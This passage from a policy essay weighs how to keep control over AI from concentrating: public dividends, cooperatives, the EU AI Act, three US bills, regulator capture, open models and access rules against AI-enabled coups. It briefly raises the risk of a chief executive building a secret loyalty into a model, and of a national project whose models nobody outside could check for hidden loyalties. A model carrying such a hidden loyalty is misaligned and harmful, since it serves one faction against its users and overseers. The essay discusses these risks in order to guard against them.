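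Other proposals would share the income from AI more widely. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on the revenue that AI generates. A government could also put shares in AI companies into a public fund and pay everyone a dividend. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but residents had no direct power to protect it. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

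Ownership has to come with votes if it is to give people a say as well as an income. German worker directors have some votes, though they had no measurable effect on wages. Electric cooperatives go further, because their customers own the local network and elect its board. About 900 cooperatives serve some 42 million Americans. A cooperative that used AI could forbid its managers to cut off a district for political reasons, and members could vote out a board that allowed it. But turnout in these elections is often below 10%, so a small group can control a cooperative too. Members would also own the network but not the AI model, so they would benefit from having several model suppliers as much as any other operator would.

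### What Europe and the United States have done

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force over AI suppliers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order changes. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fines are the same as for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

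These powers mainly concern safety. The code of practice that developers can follow to comply requires them to assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It doesn't require them to assess a company's growing hold over its customers. The AI Act also exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes, where a coup would be easiest. If the Commission withdrew a model, a plant that relied on it alone would lose its AI, so strong enforcement gives owners another reason to use more than one supplier.

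According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress was considering three serious bills on advanced AI in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
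| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the main provisions in these safety laws would limit how much AI one company may own or how many machines one official may command. The laws can also overlook concentration of control in how they define risk. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so a bloodless coup would not count.

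The SAFE AI Act would do the most to limit concentration, though indirectly. Under it, regulators could require AI companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of their work, which would let them forbid fully automated AI research. If people still do some of the research, a chief executive can't easily build a secret loyalty into the next model without someone noticing. But the commerce secretary would gain the power to order emergency halts almost immediately, while most of the act's provisions, including most of the rules that might guide the use of that power, would not take effect for 18 months.

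Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an older proposal for a testing programme in the Energy Department that would look for "adverse AI incidents", including serious erosions of civil liberties and competition. Testing a model is unlikely to reveal much about competition, which depends on who buys the model and what else they could buy.

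### Would a strong regulator become the new danger?

All three bills would give the power to block models to a department whose head the president can dismiss, so a president could threaten to withhold approval from a company that refused military work. The worry is not just theoretical, given how the government treated Anthropic, though the courts disagreed about whether that treatment was lawful.

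Supporters of regulation reply that the power can be limited. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure before the government restricts a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises due process and describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states can add to. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so states would keep some power. These limits are real, but a company that needs approval next month may give in long before a court rules. An independent commission, with members from both parties and fixed terms, would be harder for a president to use against a supplier.

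*Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026) makes a different objection, that regulation would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Fixed costs can have this effect. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $100 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Legislators can exempt smaller developers from the most expensive duties. The Energy Department programme, for example, would cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied its basic transparency rules to developers of every size, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, but publishing a report is much cheaper than passing an inspection.

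### Open models and rival states

An open model is a cheap way to protect a plant against a supplier's power, because the plant can keep running it without anyone's permission. But its developer can't recall it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. If the model is good at hacking or designing weapons, criminals can use it for those purposes too.

*AI-Enabled Coups* answers this objection by proposing different access rules for each kind of capability. Developers would share planning and strategy skills widely, and give hacking skills first to defenders of critical systems. Military skills would stay secret, but several government bodies would oversee them. The danger of a coup is greatest when only one group has access. Industrial AI can often avoid the problem, because a model can balance a power grid without knowledge of viruses or explosives.

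*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that auditors and legislators from several parties get the same access as the head of state. Current US policy partly conflicts with this recommendation. Forethought reports that, under a recent executive order, some parts of the US government will get access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

The last objection is that a country that divides control over its AI may lose to a rival that doesn't. Forethought accepts that safeguards are of little use to a democracy that cannot survive foreign competition, and prefers those that hardly slow the use of AI. Several safeguards meet this test. Requiring a second official's approval before robots act inside the country doesn't limit their use against an invader. The United States kept its two-officer rule for missiles throughout its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

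Limits on how fast AI improves are harder to defend in this way, because a rival could use the time to catch up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Their request suggests that many people in the industry would accept limits that also applied to their competitors, but it is not evidence that other governments would agree.

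Competition between states may also lead a government to merge its leading developers into one national project. That could ease the race between companies and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. But nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check its models for hidden loyalties. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises against such a project unless other dangers make it necessary. If a government builds one anyway, legislators and courts should oversee it, and several organisations should be able to sell access to its models.
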